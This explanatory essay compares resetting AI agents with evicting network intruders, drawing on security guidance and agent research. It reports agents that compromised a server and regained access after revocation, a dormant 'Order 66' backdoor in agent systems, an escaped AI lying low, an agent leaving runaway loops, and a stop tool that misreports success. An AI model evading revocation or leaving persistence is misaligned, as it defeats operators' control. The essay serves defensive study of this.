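# Resetting AI agents and evicting intruders: where the comparison fails

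## How intruders are evicted, how agents are reset, and why the two are compared

In computer security, eviction means removing an intruder from a network, along with everything that would let the intruder back in. An intruder is a person or group using a computer system without the owner's permission. Intruders who want to stay prepare for being noticed by copying passwords, adding their own accounts, or installing a small program that starts whenever the machine does. Each of these is a foothold, meaning anything that gives an intruder continuing access. An intruder who keeps one foothold can often rebuild the others, so government agencies publish detailed procedures for removing them all.

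AI agents raise a problem that looks similar. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it act on computers and services. Operators stop and restart agents for many reasons, such as when a task ends, a session crashes or an agent does something it should not. Resetting an agent means ending one run of it (an instance) and starting again without some or all of its state. The old instance may have left behind passwords, running programs and scheduled jobs, and several writers on agent security recommend removing them with the steps that security teams use against intruders. The two problems occurred together in July 2026, when OpenAI took offline a server that its agents had compromised and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents got through again within days by another flaw.

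### Evicting an intruder

The fullest public instructions for an eviction followed the SolarWinds breach. Hackers had added malicious code to several versions of Orion, a network-monitoring product made by SolarWinds, and used it to enter the networks of multiple US government agencies. They then moved into Microsoft's cloud services by compromising the systems that verify users' identities. In April 2021 the US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The following month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian government networks, published its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*. Goldstein wrote in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* that the purpose was to make it less likely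 that the intruder "retains a foothold".

CISA told agencies to start by establishing which of their systems trusted one another, and then to list every credential (a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system) stored or used on the Orion server. Investigators had to trace which systems each credential had been used to access, and which other credentials someone could have obtained there. An agency that could not confirm all this activity was harmless had to act as if the intruder held the most powerful administrator credential on the server. In many cases the intruder might have had months of access.

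Investigators also look for persistence, the security term for techniques deliberately used to keep access through restarts and password changes. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models clean up breached machines, lists about twenty such techniques, including scheduled tasks, extra login keys, unauthorized local accounts, database backdoors and altered web-server settings. Many of these look like ordinary system administration. The use of a stolen password is even harder to spot because it resembles the owner's normal activity.

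The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), joint advice from the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, warns responders against removing a foothold as soon as they find it. An intruder probably has several credentials, and if responders reset one early, the intruder will use another, create new ones, or forge the tickets that Windows networks issue at login. Blocking internet addresses one at a time is "whack-a-mole" and leaves the intruder free to change tactics. An intruder who knows that the defenders are watching may also hide the evidence or set off ransomware. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) likewise tells agencies to account for every means of persistent access before they begin eradication, because intruders with several backdoors can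 otherwise "hop back into 'clean' areas". The intruder remains inside while the search goes on, so CISA asks defenders to weigh that risk against the risk of acting on incomplete information.

The next step is containment, which *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines as preventing an incident from expanding. This is the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it replaced a 2012 edition. Containment can be as small as moving one infected laptop to an isolated network, or it can be drastic. After SolarWinds, CISA expected an affected agency to disconnect its whole network from the internet for three to five days. An agency could keep part of its network online only if it could authoritatively identify every compromised machine and account.

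With the network cut off, the agency removes the footholds in a fixed order. Administrators first reset the password for krbtgt, the account used to encrypt and sign login tickets on a Windows network. They must reset it twice, because the account keeps its two most recent passwords, and must wait for the first reset to spread before starting the second. While they wait, they delete the malware they already found. They then check the software on network devices against known good copies from the manufacturer, and cancel any login token that nobody can account for.

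The agency does a fresh installation on machines that the intruder altered, but may not need to on machines where the intruder only read data. It then changes the credentials for administrators, service accounts, every ordinary user account, and the local accounts on each computer, as well as the keys that control network equipment. It revokes all existing tokens for Microsoft's cloud, restarts every server and workstation, and checks that each task is complete on each system. CISA insisted that agencies carry out the steps fully and in the order listed.

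An eviction also has to close the intruder's way in, because a rebuilt machine with the old flaw is open to the same attack. Nelson and colleagues count this as part of eradication, alongside deleting malware and disabling breached accounts. They note that an organisation may have to replace the hardware when facing a very skilled intruder whose methods are only partly known.

Defenders then watch for renewed activity. CISA asked for heightened monitoring in the hours, days and weeks after reconnection because this intruder had shown "extreme patience". If activity reappears, responders following CISA's playbooks go back to investigating until they know the true extent of the breach, so an eviction may take several rounds.

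The NIST guide leaves out detailed instructions of this kind, on the grounds that techniques change too often and differ too much between organisations for one static document. In 2025 CISA released a tool for producing them, the Eviction Strategies Tool, which MITRE, a US research organisation, developed under contract. A responder enters what the intruder did, either in free text or as entries from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques. A web application then matches those techniques with countermeasures from COUN7ER, a database of more than 100, and exports the result as a plan. Jermaine Roebuck, who leads threat hunting at the agency, said that organisations had struggled for years to identify the right steps and put them in the correct order. The plan covers only techniques that someone has observed, so responders must still search for footholds that nobody has noticed.

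### What an agent consists of

The parts of an agent reside in different places. Its model weights are the numbers that training produced, and many instances can run on the same weights at once. An operator or user supplies its instructions and task as text, including standing rules, a goal and descriptions of the available tools. The context is all of the model's input during the current run, including those instructions, the conversation so far and the output of each command. Its size is limited. Stored memory consists of notes, summaries and databases that the system keeps outside the context and loads when they seem useful.

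The last part is the footprint, which is everything an instance holds or has created outside its own context, including credentials, processes, files, schedules and cloud resources. Memory files that an instance wrote are also part of its footprint, but they need separate treatment because they are meant to be read by a later instance. Even an ordinary request can create a footprint. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to "investigate the failed deployment", which may read files, start processes, open network connections, use credentials and change configurations. The user who asked for the investigation may not know that the agent did any of this.

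Credentials are the part of the footprint that matters most for access. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the keys and tokens an agent uses to call outside services from credentials it comes across while working, such as a one-time password in an email. Some credentials stay valid throughout an agent's sessions, while others expire after a set time unless someone renews them. Many agent frameworks steer developers towards storing keys in unencrypted environment variables, which other programs on the same machine can often read.

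*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines a scenario it calls "Order 66", in which a trigger activates a dormant compromise somewhere in an agent system. Its list of places for investigators to check covers the base model and any add-on weights, startup prompts, identity files, plugins, tool descriptions, memory databases, search indexes, summaries and policy settings. An investigator who compared only the model's weights with a clean copy could miss the most likely hiding places.

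### Five depths of reset

An agent has several parts, so it can be reset at different depths. Five are common. An operator can clear the agent's context, kill its process, destroy the isolated environment in which it runs, revoke its credentials and delete its resources, or withdraw the model. Each leaves something different untouched.

The shallowest reset clears the context. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers ran coding agents unattended for tens of hours and found that after a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops. Automatic summaries of the conversation did not fix this, so the researchers reset the session every hour. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received a message telling it to update its memory files. The next session began with an empty context and the same files. The researchers kept these files on purpose, but clearing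 a context also leaves in place any credentials on the machine and any programs still running there, whether or not anyone wanted to keep them.

The successor instance is the one that takes over the work after a reset, usually on the same model. It often receives other information as well as files. In *Forage V2* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, a session can fail because of an error, a timeout or a full context. The system first tries to salvage the work the failed agent saved to disk. If it can't, it deploys a replacement with a summary of what the earlier agent had done.

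Clearing stored memory is an extra step that an operator can add to a reset of any depth. Deleting the original record may not be enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a deleted fact can still reach the model through a summary, a cached copy, a user profile or an embedding (a numerical representation of text that search systems use). To remove it, the system has to trace everything derived from the deleted record, invalidate it, and rebuild the rest from authorised sources. Developers rarely measure whether this works, and an agent can complete its task correctly while the deleted fact still shapes its answers.

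Killing the process goes one step further than clearing the context because it ends the running program. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes the effect in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a lead agent can direct a team of others. When the session stops, the teammates' processes end, and the team's coordination state and anything a teammate held only in its context are lost. The task list stays on disk, and a resumed session keeps its tasks. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found in tests of coding agents that scheduled tasks also persisted after a session ended and later resumed, although one task did not fire when the agent ran without an interactive screen. The agents' own commands for listing and stopping scheduled tasks were unreliable.

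A killed process may also have started others that keep running. According to *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026), the documentation of agent tests often does not say whether these have stopped. For SWE-bench, a widely used test of repairing software, the documents describe a time limit and a cleanup control, but they do not state that everything the agent's processes started has finished before grading begins.

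An agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is often a container or a virtual machine. Destroying the sandbox ends the processes inside it and deletes its files, unless the operator saves them first. Some systems save files by design. The controller in *TenonAgent* (2026) stops sending new actions to a sandbox, exports the files in designated directories, and commits a record from which it can rebuild before it destroys the sandbox. Later it starts a new sandbox from the recorded base environment and restores the saved files, including any that nobody meant to keep.

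Other systems reuse part of the environment to save time. The order of steps then matters, because an open document or a delayed request can carry over from one run into the next. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) describes a procedure for preparing simulated desktops used to train agents. The procedure freezes incoming traffic and lets pending saves and background work finish. It then sets up clean documents and new connection points, and admits the next run only after readiness checks.

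Even completely destroying a sandbox does not remove what the agent set up outside it. A cloud server that the agent rented, or an access key that it created on another company's platform, can outlast the sandbox by months. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* reviews several test protocols, including one whose documents describe restoring the virtual machine but do not establish whether the restoration covers services outside it.

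To reach those, an operator has to revoke credentials and delete resources. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns against stopping after revoking credentials. Revocation ends an agent's active access, but its registration and the trust that other systems place in it may remain as "a dormant but persistent threat". Full removal, or de-provisioning, deletes the agent's identity at the central identity service and invalidates the credentials attached to it. The service then notifies every connected organisation so that each can remove the agent from its access lists. Somebody must also shut down any resources the agent owned or transfer them to a new owner.

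Delegation makes revocation harder. Some tokens allow their holder to make a more restricted copy and hand it to a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. If a user then revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to extend the revocation to its sub-agents and any agents they delegated to. One partial remedy is to limit each credential to a fixed number of operations, which limits the damage if revocation comes late. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also rates revocation as harder for agents than for departing employees, and lists many events that should trigger it, including the end of a task, a change of prompt or model, a poisoned memory and a leaked credential. None of this changes the model, so a successor instance with the same weights, the same task and fresh credentials can do what its predecessor did.

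The remaining depth is to withdraw the model, so that no instance runs on its weights any more. It is the only one of the five that removes the tendencies training gave the model, but used alone it leaves nearly everything else in place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns responders not to assume that a new model ends an incident, since the replacement may read the same poisoned memory and hold the same keys. A deeper reset therefore does not automatically include the shallower ones. An operator can withdraw a model and forget to revoke its credentials, or delete every cloud resource and keep the memory files.

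However deep the reset, a leftover is any part of the footprint that nobody decided to keep but that survives anyway, such as a forgotten server still running after the sandbox is gone. The memory files in the hourly resets were not leftovers, because they were carried over on purpose.

### The case for treating a reset as an eviction

The comparison is appealing because in both cases ending the visible activity makes the problem look solved but does not end access. A security team that deletes malware may leave the intruder with a working password. Similarly, an operator who closes an agent's session may leave behind a valid key in a file and a job scheduled for midnight.

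Writers on agent security already apply this sequence to agents. The incident checklist in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, begins by isolating the agent, which involves revoking its credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing its queues and taking a snapshot of its sandbox. Responders then find the cause, close it, and keep a timeline under the headings of detection, containment, eradication and recovery. The response to an "Order 66" event is similar and adds that investigators should rebuild memories from records of known origin. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies containment, neutralisation and recovery to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. It warns that such a system might lie low while people restore the infrastructure they had shut down, much as a patient intruder would. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies issued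 joint guidance on adopting agents carefully.

Set side by side, the steps line up closely.

| Evicting an intruder | Resetting an agent |
|---|---|
| Find every foothold | List the whole footprint |
| Disconnect the network | Block outgoing traffic and freeze queues |
| Remove footholds together | Stop processes and delete schedules together |
| Replace all credentials | Revoke keys and tokens, including those of sub-agents |
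| Rebuild machines from clean copies | Recreate the sandbox and rebuild stored memory from trusted records |
| Close the way in | Fix the permission, tool or flaw behind the problem |
| Watch for a return | Monitor the successor instance |

A close match between the steps is not yet a reason to follow them. Eviction takes its shape from facts about intruders, and the procedure carries over only as far as those facts also hold for agents. As an argument, the comparison has four premises:

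1. The evicted party has no right to anything it holds.
2. What survives was planted to survive.
3. Removal is rare enough to justify a special effort.
4. The next user of the system does not share the evicted party's aims.

Therefore, a reset should copy an eviction.

The first premise lets responders remove things without sorting them. If an intruder has no right to anything they hold, responders can revoke every credential and delete every program they trace to the intruder, without owing anyone an explanation for the loss. The second premise is why responders work in secret and insist on acting everywhere at once. Someone who plants one backdoor has probably planted a spare, and will use it on learning that the first is gone.

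The third premise concerns the disruption that an eviction causes. Few organisations could routinely disconnect from the internet for several days, but they may accept doing so once, after a serious breach. The fourth premise allows the work to end. When an agency's staff log back in to a clean network, they have no wish to reopen the intruder's way in, so the defenders need to watch only for the intruder and others like them.

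If all four premises hold for agents, an operator should treat an old instance's entire footprint as suspect. The operator would cut the instance off before it could react, remove everything in one coordinated operation, replace the credentials, rebuild from clean copies, and hand the system to a successor that has no reason to undo the work.

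## Agents hold access and resources they were given

The comparison first assumes that the evicted party has no right to anything it holds. This is close to true of an intruder, but an agent usually starts with access that its operator gave it, and uses it to build things the operator asked for. The rights at stake belong to people, both the operator who granted the access and the colleagues and customers who depend on what the agent built.

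An agent's *authorised footprint* is the part of its footprint that it was given by someone entitled to give it, plus whatever it created within the limits of that permission. The rest, such as a password the agent found in a file and used without asking, is unauthorised. The first premise holds only for the unauthorised part, and a team that finds such a password in use has good reason to follow the eviction procedure. When an agent has simply done its job, nearly all of its footprint may be authorised.

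Sorting a footprint takes three questions:

- **Grant:** did someone entitled to give this access give it?
- **Use:** did the agent use it as that person intended?
- **Need:** does anyone still need the result?

Nobody granted an intruder's access or intended any use of it, and the owner has no need for a backdoor. With an agent, whether access was granted, whether it was used as intended and whether it is still needed can have different answers. An operator may grant access to a database that the agent then misuses. An agent may rent a server with permission, use it properly and leave it running after the work is done. It may also create an account without permission, and a colleague who doesn't know the account was unauthorized may then build on it.

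### One footprint, item by item

Suppose an online shop has an agent working on its delivery system. It has permission to deploy software, propose changes to the shop's code, create accounts on its servers and delegate work to other agents. After a month the team decides to reset it. By then the agent has deployed a live service, opened a code change, created an account that a nightly backup uses, passed a token to a sub-agent and scheduled a weekly report.

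The live service tells customers when their orders will arrive. The agent deployed it at the team's request and customers use it every day, so the team should keep it running and transfer it to a named person. If the service signs in to the order database with a key issued to the agent, the team needs to give the service its own key before revoking the agent's. Finding an owner is easier when somebody was responsible from the start. Microsoft requires every agent identity in Entra, its identity-management service, to have a human sponsor, who can decide whether the agent is still needed.

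The open code change is a proposal waiting for review and gives nobody access to anything, so the team can keep it and assign it to an engineer. If the agent misbehaved, the engineer should read the change with that in mind but should not delete it straight away. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining suspect material and recording its origin before deleting it, because a repair can otherwise destroy the evidence of what happened.

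The backup account is harder to deal with. The agent created it for a test, and an engineer later set the nightly backup to sign in with it. To an investigator, it would look like a common kind of foothold, a local account that no administrator remembers creating. But the agent had permission to create it, and the shop now relies on it for backups, though nobody planned that. The team should create a new account that the infrastructure staff own and that can only run backups. They should then switch the backup to it and delete the old account once a backup has succeeded. Until the old account is deleted, anything with a copy of its password can still sign in.

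The token lets a sub-agent look up deliveries with a courier company. The team no longer needs those lookups and should revoke the token, but another team's agent may be using the same sub-agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, would have revocation invalidate every credential derived from the original grant, including those of sub-agents. Where full termination would cause significant loss, it would narrow the agent's permissions instead. *VERA* (2026) warns that a cascade down the chain can cut off shared agents that still have permission by another route. It represents delegation as a graph $G$, in which each link is one grant of authority. When somebody withdraws the link $e$, the agents that should lose access are

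$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

These are the agents that had a chain of valid grants before the withdrawal and have none after it. The two proposals are compatible if each credential records the grant it came from. The shop can then cancel everything derived from this team's grant and leave the other team's alone.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, also point out that a shared sub-agent that keeps running might finish the first team's queued work under the second team's permission. Their protocol lets a task continue only after a fresh check ties it to a permission independent of the withdrawn one. They also show that a task can still take effect after an operator has cancelled it, revoked its token and seen its process exit, because another company's queue had already accepted the request. In three test runs that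 relied on cancelling the task or withdrawing its authority, an action scheduled earlier still went through. In two runs that also blocked the old authority at the receiving service, the service rejected the action.

The scheduled report goes to a project group that has since disbanded, so the team should delete it. If people still read it, the team would need to give it a new owner and check that it is still allowed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an action authorised last week may no longer be permitted today. Removing the agent from the company's list of members might not stop the report either. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a scheduled job on the code-hosting platform keeps running after the user behind it leaves the organisation, as long as that user's account is still active.

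The team could avoid this sorting by following a simpler rule, either removing everything the agent touched, as in an eviction, or removing only what looks malicious.

| Item | Decision | If the team removes everything | If the team removes only what looks malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Keep and transfer to a named owner | Customers lose their delivery dates | The service runs on the agent's key with nobody responsible for it |
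| Code change | Keep and assign to an engineer | The shop loses finished work and a record of what the agent did | The change waits with no one to answer for it |
| Backup account | Transfer the backup to a new account, then delete the old one | Backups fail, perhaps unnoticed until someone needs one | The account resembles a foothold, so the team may delete it and break the backups anyway |
| Sub-agent's token | Revoke this team's grant | The other team's work may stop | The token keeps working |
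| Scheduled report | Delete | No harm | Company figures keep going to people who have moved on |

IT departments already know that removing too much access can cause damage. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* covers automated jobs whose owner has left the company. These jobs can fail if they use connections tied to the owner's account, and administrators repair them by assigning a new co-owner.

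*Lingering Authority* (2026) tested the effect of leaving temporary access in place after a coding agent's task ends. It compared two systems that performed equally well during the task, but only one of them, PORTICO, withdrew the access when the task closed. Afterwards, PORTICO blocked the agent from reusing the access in all ten runs, and the other system allowed it in all ten. In a separate test, the system without revocation carried out all six forbidden writes. The second system was designed not to revoke access, so the result does not show how often real products leave access open. It does show that good behaviour during a task does not close access afterwards. A search for malicious items would miss such access, because nothing about it is malicious until someone misuses it.

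### Revoking a session and removing an identity

"Revoking an agent's access" can mean ending its session or revoking its identity. A session is a period of access that starts when a person or program signs in or obtains a temporary credential. An identity is the lasting record, such as an account, that entitles its holder to start new sessions.

On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, programs often work through a role, a set of permissions that approved users and programs can take on temporarily. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, when an administrator revokes a role's active sessions, AWS blocks everyone who took on the role before that moment or within about 30 seconds after it. People can therefore lose unsaved work, and other agents can lose their sessions. Anyone who takes on the role later is unaffected, and legitimate users have to request new credentials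 to carry on.

A successor instance that starts a minute later therefore gets the same access as its predecessor. The operator usually wants this, because the job isn't finished and a successor that couldn't read the code or the database couldn't continue it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* favours a design with the same effect, in which one stable identity record outlasts a series of short-lived, narrow credentials. By contrast, nobody issues new credentials to an evicted intruder. If an operator resets an agent because it misused its access, the operator also has to change what the identity permits before the successor starts, because ending the agent's sessions only interrupts the misuse.

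An operator can go further and disable or delete the identity. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities* explains that disabling stops an agent from obtaining tokens but keeps its identity and the information attached to it. Microsoft recommends disabling for investigations and gradual shutdowns, and deletion for permanent retirement. Administrators have 30 days to reverse a deletion. Entra creates agent identities from a shared template called a blueprint. Deleting the blueprint also deletes every agent identity made from it, sometimes hours or days later, so an operator who wants to retire one agent should not delete the blueprint.

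Agents often have no separate identity to remove. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance report on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, found that 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for their agents and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey. Deleting a shared account cuts off every program that uses it, and deleting a person's account locks out that person. Even an identity made for one agent may cover many runs, because the same configuration can run as thousands of instances at once (*AI Identity*, 2026). Infrastructure can at least tell instances apart if it gives each one its own short-lived certificate.

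### Permissions that an agent has already used

Permission that an operator granted properly can also lapse. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works relevant to agents that keep state between sessions, and found that the literature usually treats credentials "as configuration rather than governed state". This means a credential loads in the same form every time the agent starts. If it were governed state, it would carry a record of who granted it and for what purpose, and would lapse when that permission did. Only 72 of the works dealt with authority, meaning whatever permits stored information to influence an action, and only 27 offered any way of rolling state back. The reviewers found almost nothing on retiring a token after its permission had lapsed, or on tracing which credential had allowed which action. They call their collection a map of the field rather than a census, and it covers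 research, so companies may handle credentials better or worse.

The gap causes trouble when an operator restores an agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. Restoring reverses the agent's state but not what it has done elsewhere. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with a simulated bank. An agent made a payment, was restored to a checkpoint from before the payment, and paid again. The bank could detect a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number, so the bank processed the request as a new payment. The duplicate payment occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

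Resetting an agent can also restore a single-use approval it has already used. When the researchers returned an agent to the point just after it received an approval, it held the approval again and had no memory of using it. An approval service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time in both attempts. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

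These were small tests with one model, but Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated actions and similar faults in 12 agent frameworks. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. They propose a system, not yet built, that would record each irreversible action and give a restored agent the recorded result instead of letting it act again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out rules for software that pauses and resumes agents, and its checks include whether the software uses each answer to an approval request only once.

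In each of these tests, someone had granted the agent its access, and the agent used it properly the first time. An operator who checks only whether access was granted would give it back to the restored agent. The list of an agent's footprint therefore needs to record which permissions have been used up, and the operator has to store that record where restoring the agent cannot undo it.

### Intruders with valid accounts

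Security professionals could object that intruders often have valid access too, since many sign in to real accounts with stolen passwords. Employers also revoke access they granted when employees leave. If organisations routinely remove valid access in both cases, it is hard to see why an agent's valid access should be treated differently.

An intruder with a stolen password is using someone else's valid account, so removing the intruder means returning the account to its owner. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* describes blocking a user until an administrator changes the password, which shuts out anyone misusing stolen credentials. The owner then signs in with the new password and has the same permissions as before. An agent's own account has no earlier owner because the operator created it for the agent, and its next user will probably be the successor instance.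 Changing the password does not determine what the account should be allowed to do or who should be responsible for it.

The objection is stronger for agents that work under a person's identity. That person owns the account, and a new password gives them sole control again. But the owner or their employer let the agent use the account, so someone still has to sort through what it built there. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that logs often record an agent's actions as the user's, which makes the sorting harder.

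### Employee offboarding as a closer comparison

A departing employee is a better model for a reset than an intruder. Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination* gives the text of a standard US security control for ending someone's employment. The organisation must disable the person's access within a set period, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview on security topics, collect property such as keys and identification cards, and retain access to the information and systems the person controlled. TAMU-CC's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, a Texas university's version, sets the period at 72 hours from the employee's last day.

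Eviction involves no such duty to retain what the person controlled. An organisation offboarding an employee assumes that the employee's work belongs to it and that somebody will carry it on, which is how the shop's team treated the live service and the backup. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also compares agents to employees, calling an agent in a company a "non-human employee" whose departure should follow a structured process. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and found that only 21% had formal processes for decommissioning agents. Token Security, which financed the survey and helped write the questions, sells agent security products and so had an interest in finding a gap.

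The comparison with employees also fails because an employee who leaves does not normally start the same job again a few minutes later with the same access, as a successor instance often does. A job transfer is closer to a reset in some ways. Under Open Security Architecture's *PS-05 Personnel Transfer*, the organisation may close old accounts, open new ones and keep the records in the old accounts available. But a transferred employee gets a different job with different access, and a reset usually changes neither.

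An employer also offboards one person at a time, whereas an operator may have hundreds of instances running under the identity it wants to close. A 72-hour limit for revoking access may be tolerable for a former employee, but an agent can do a great deal in that time. Even after the operator revokes an agent's access, its sub-agents may not lose theirs immediately.

The exit interview is the hardest step to reproduce. A departing employee can explain what they set up and why, and their former manager can call them a week later if the backup fails. Once the operator clears an instance's context, that instance can no longer explain anything, and its successor may know only what the memory files contain. The operator can ask the agent to list what it set up before the reset, but early work may have dropped out of its context, so somebody has to check the list against logs. The shop's team could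 sort its agent's footprint only because it had a complete list, which included the account that no administrator remembered creating.

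## Agents leave things running without meaning to

The comparison also assumes that somebody planted whatever survives, which is reasonable when dealing with an intruder. MITRE's catalogue of persistence techniques describes an adversary trying to keep a foothold. Its *Persistence* entry for attacks on AI systems does the same, and adds poisoned training data and manipulated models.

An agent can leave similar things behind without any such purpose. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes tests of agents that had email, chat accounts and file system access. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to keep watching in case the file went stale. Ash started two endlessly looping background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly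 predicted wasted resources and scripts that would be hard to kill later. It then left the two loops running and offered to build a larger version.

The researchers had designed the request to trap the agent in a loop, so it was not an everyday one. Ash wrote scripts with no stopping condition, but it told the researchers what it had set up, and nothing in the exchange suggests that it wrote the scripts to keep its access.

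### Processes that outlive their parents

When one program starts another, the operating system records the first as the parent and the second as its child. A child does not automatically end when its parent does. On Linux, the system usually hands an orphaned child to the first process, called init, and the child keeps running. An agent that runs a test suite typically starts a shell, which starts the test program, which may start more processes. Closing the agent may end only the top of that chain.

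In a forum post titled *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported that four test processes started by the agent had kept running after the user closed the editor. They ran for between 19 and more than 25 hours, each using about 100% of a processor core. Someone replied that this was a known bug. The wrapper around the agent's commands could hang while starting, and nothing removed the old process when the agent tried again. Another user, in *Possible memory leak with test command?*, found test processes still running after the agent's conversations had ended. The agent had been using a test command that stays open to watch for changes, and switching to one that runs the tests once and exits fixed the problem. Two complaints aren't enough to show how common the problem is, but both have ordinary explanations.

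*Ring-0 by Default*, published in October 2026, tested whether agents can reliably stop what they have started. The study looked in coding agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found none for 65 of them, most of which were protections such as resource limits and tamper-proof logs. It then ran thirteen experiments on three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

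For the stop test, the researchers placed each agent in a fresh container with no route to the internet. A script replaced the model and issued the agent's own commands. They then checked the container directly, because a tool might wrongly report success.

In Claude Code, the stop command reported success and deleted the task from the agent's list, but the process kept running under init in all five runs. Codex CLI stopped its tasks precisely, by sending the terminal the same interrupt that Ctrl-C sends. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. The researchers traced the unreliable control to the task's ID, which can refer to the shell that launched a command rather than to the command's own process.

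This is direct evidence against the premise, because no model took part in the test, so nothing in it could have wanted the process to survive. The evidence is narrow, since it covers one version of each product and five runs per agent. The researchers have notified the vendors, and they recommend that a task's ID cover a process and all its descendants and that the agent verify each stop.

### Clean-up code that a kill skips

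Many programs clean up as they exit, for example by telling a cloud provider to shut down a sandbox they have rented. This works only if the program has time to run its shutdown code. To stop a program, a platform normally sends it a request to exit. If the program takes too long, the platform kills it, and none of its code runs after that. Docker, a widely used tool for running containers, waits ten seconds by default before killing the program.

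Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, examined what this does to deployed agents. They compared the documentation of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with that of Docker and two other container platforms, looking for statements that conflict in practice. For example, LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish after a request to stop, but Docker kills it after ten. An AI model extracted 45 candidate conflicts. Two of the researchers checked them by hand, discarded 11, and merged the rest into 14 guarantees a deployment needs to provide. The team then read the code and configuration of 433 open-source agent systems to see which guarantees applied to each system and whether it met them.

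Of these systems, 22 create sandboxes or other billable resources. In 14 of them, killing the system would leave the resources running, because the code to release them runs only at normal shutdown or doesn't exist. The researchers judged this from the code and did not test it live, which would have required paid accounts with the providers.

They did test most of the other guarantees by running 12 of the systems and interrupting them in seven ways. Of the 16 failures they had predicted from the code, 14 occurred. Both exceptions came from one system, whose downloaded container image had safeguards that were not in its public code. The figure of 14 in 22 is therefore a credible prediction of how these systems would behave, but it counts designs, not abandoned sandboxes. A provider's time limit might also shut down some of the sandboxes.

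The same study found the opposite failure more often. Of the 265 systems that need to keep conversations, paused tasks or memories between requests, 99 (37.4%) would lose them in an ordinary restart. The figure rises to 110 (41.5%) when the platform replaces the container, as it does in an update. Among 56 systems that pause for a person's input, 23 would lose the paused task if they restarted while waiting.

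These two failures together are hard to reconcile with the premise. An intruder's footholds survive because the intruder deliberately put them where they would last. Many of these agent systems lose things their developers meant to keep, and some also leave behind things nobody needs any more. What survives depends largely on where the software happened to put it. A restart erases a conversation held in a program's memory but doesn't affect a sandbox on another company's platform.

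Developers have mostly repaired failures that interrupt work or lose state. Mastouri and colleagues searched 39,261 code changes and issue reports and found 122 repairs of failures caused by stops, restarts and similar events. Of the 111 that concerned one of the 14 guarantees, 62 dealt with interrupted work and 39 with lost state. Only ten dealt with resources left running or with output that a user never received, probably because users complain about a lost conversation, while an abandoned sandbox may go unnoticed until somebody reads the bill. Six repairs, in five projects, made the system check at startup for resources that interrupted runs had left behind and release them. The study covers only LangGraph and public projects with at least ten stars on GitHub, so company systems may do better or worse.

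Clean-up can fail even before an agent starts work. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service built by Amazon that in two weeks created 3.1 million sandboxes for training coding agents. A training program may request a sandbox and time out. If the platform has already accepted the request, it can still create the sandbox, and the program's next attempt creates another. In one stress test, 5,904 sandboxes remained until an automatic sweep removed them at the end. At the peak, there were at least 4,181 more sandboxes than agents could use at once.

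The team found two other ways for a sandbox to outlast the program that requested it. The platform may create the sandbox but return an error, so the program has no record of it. A request to delete a sandbox may also fail, or the reply may get lost, while the program continues as if the deletion had worked.

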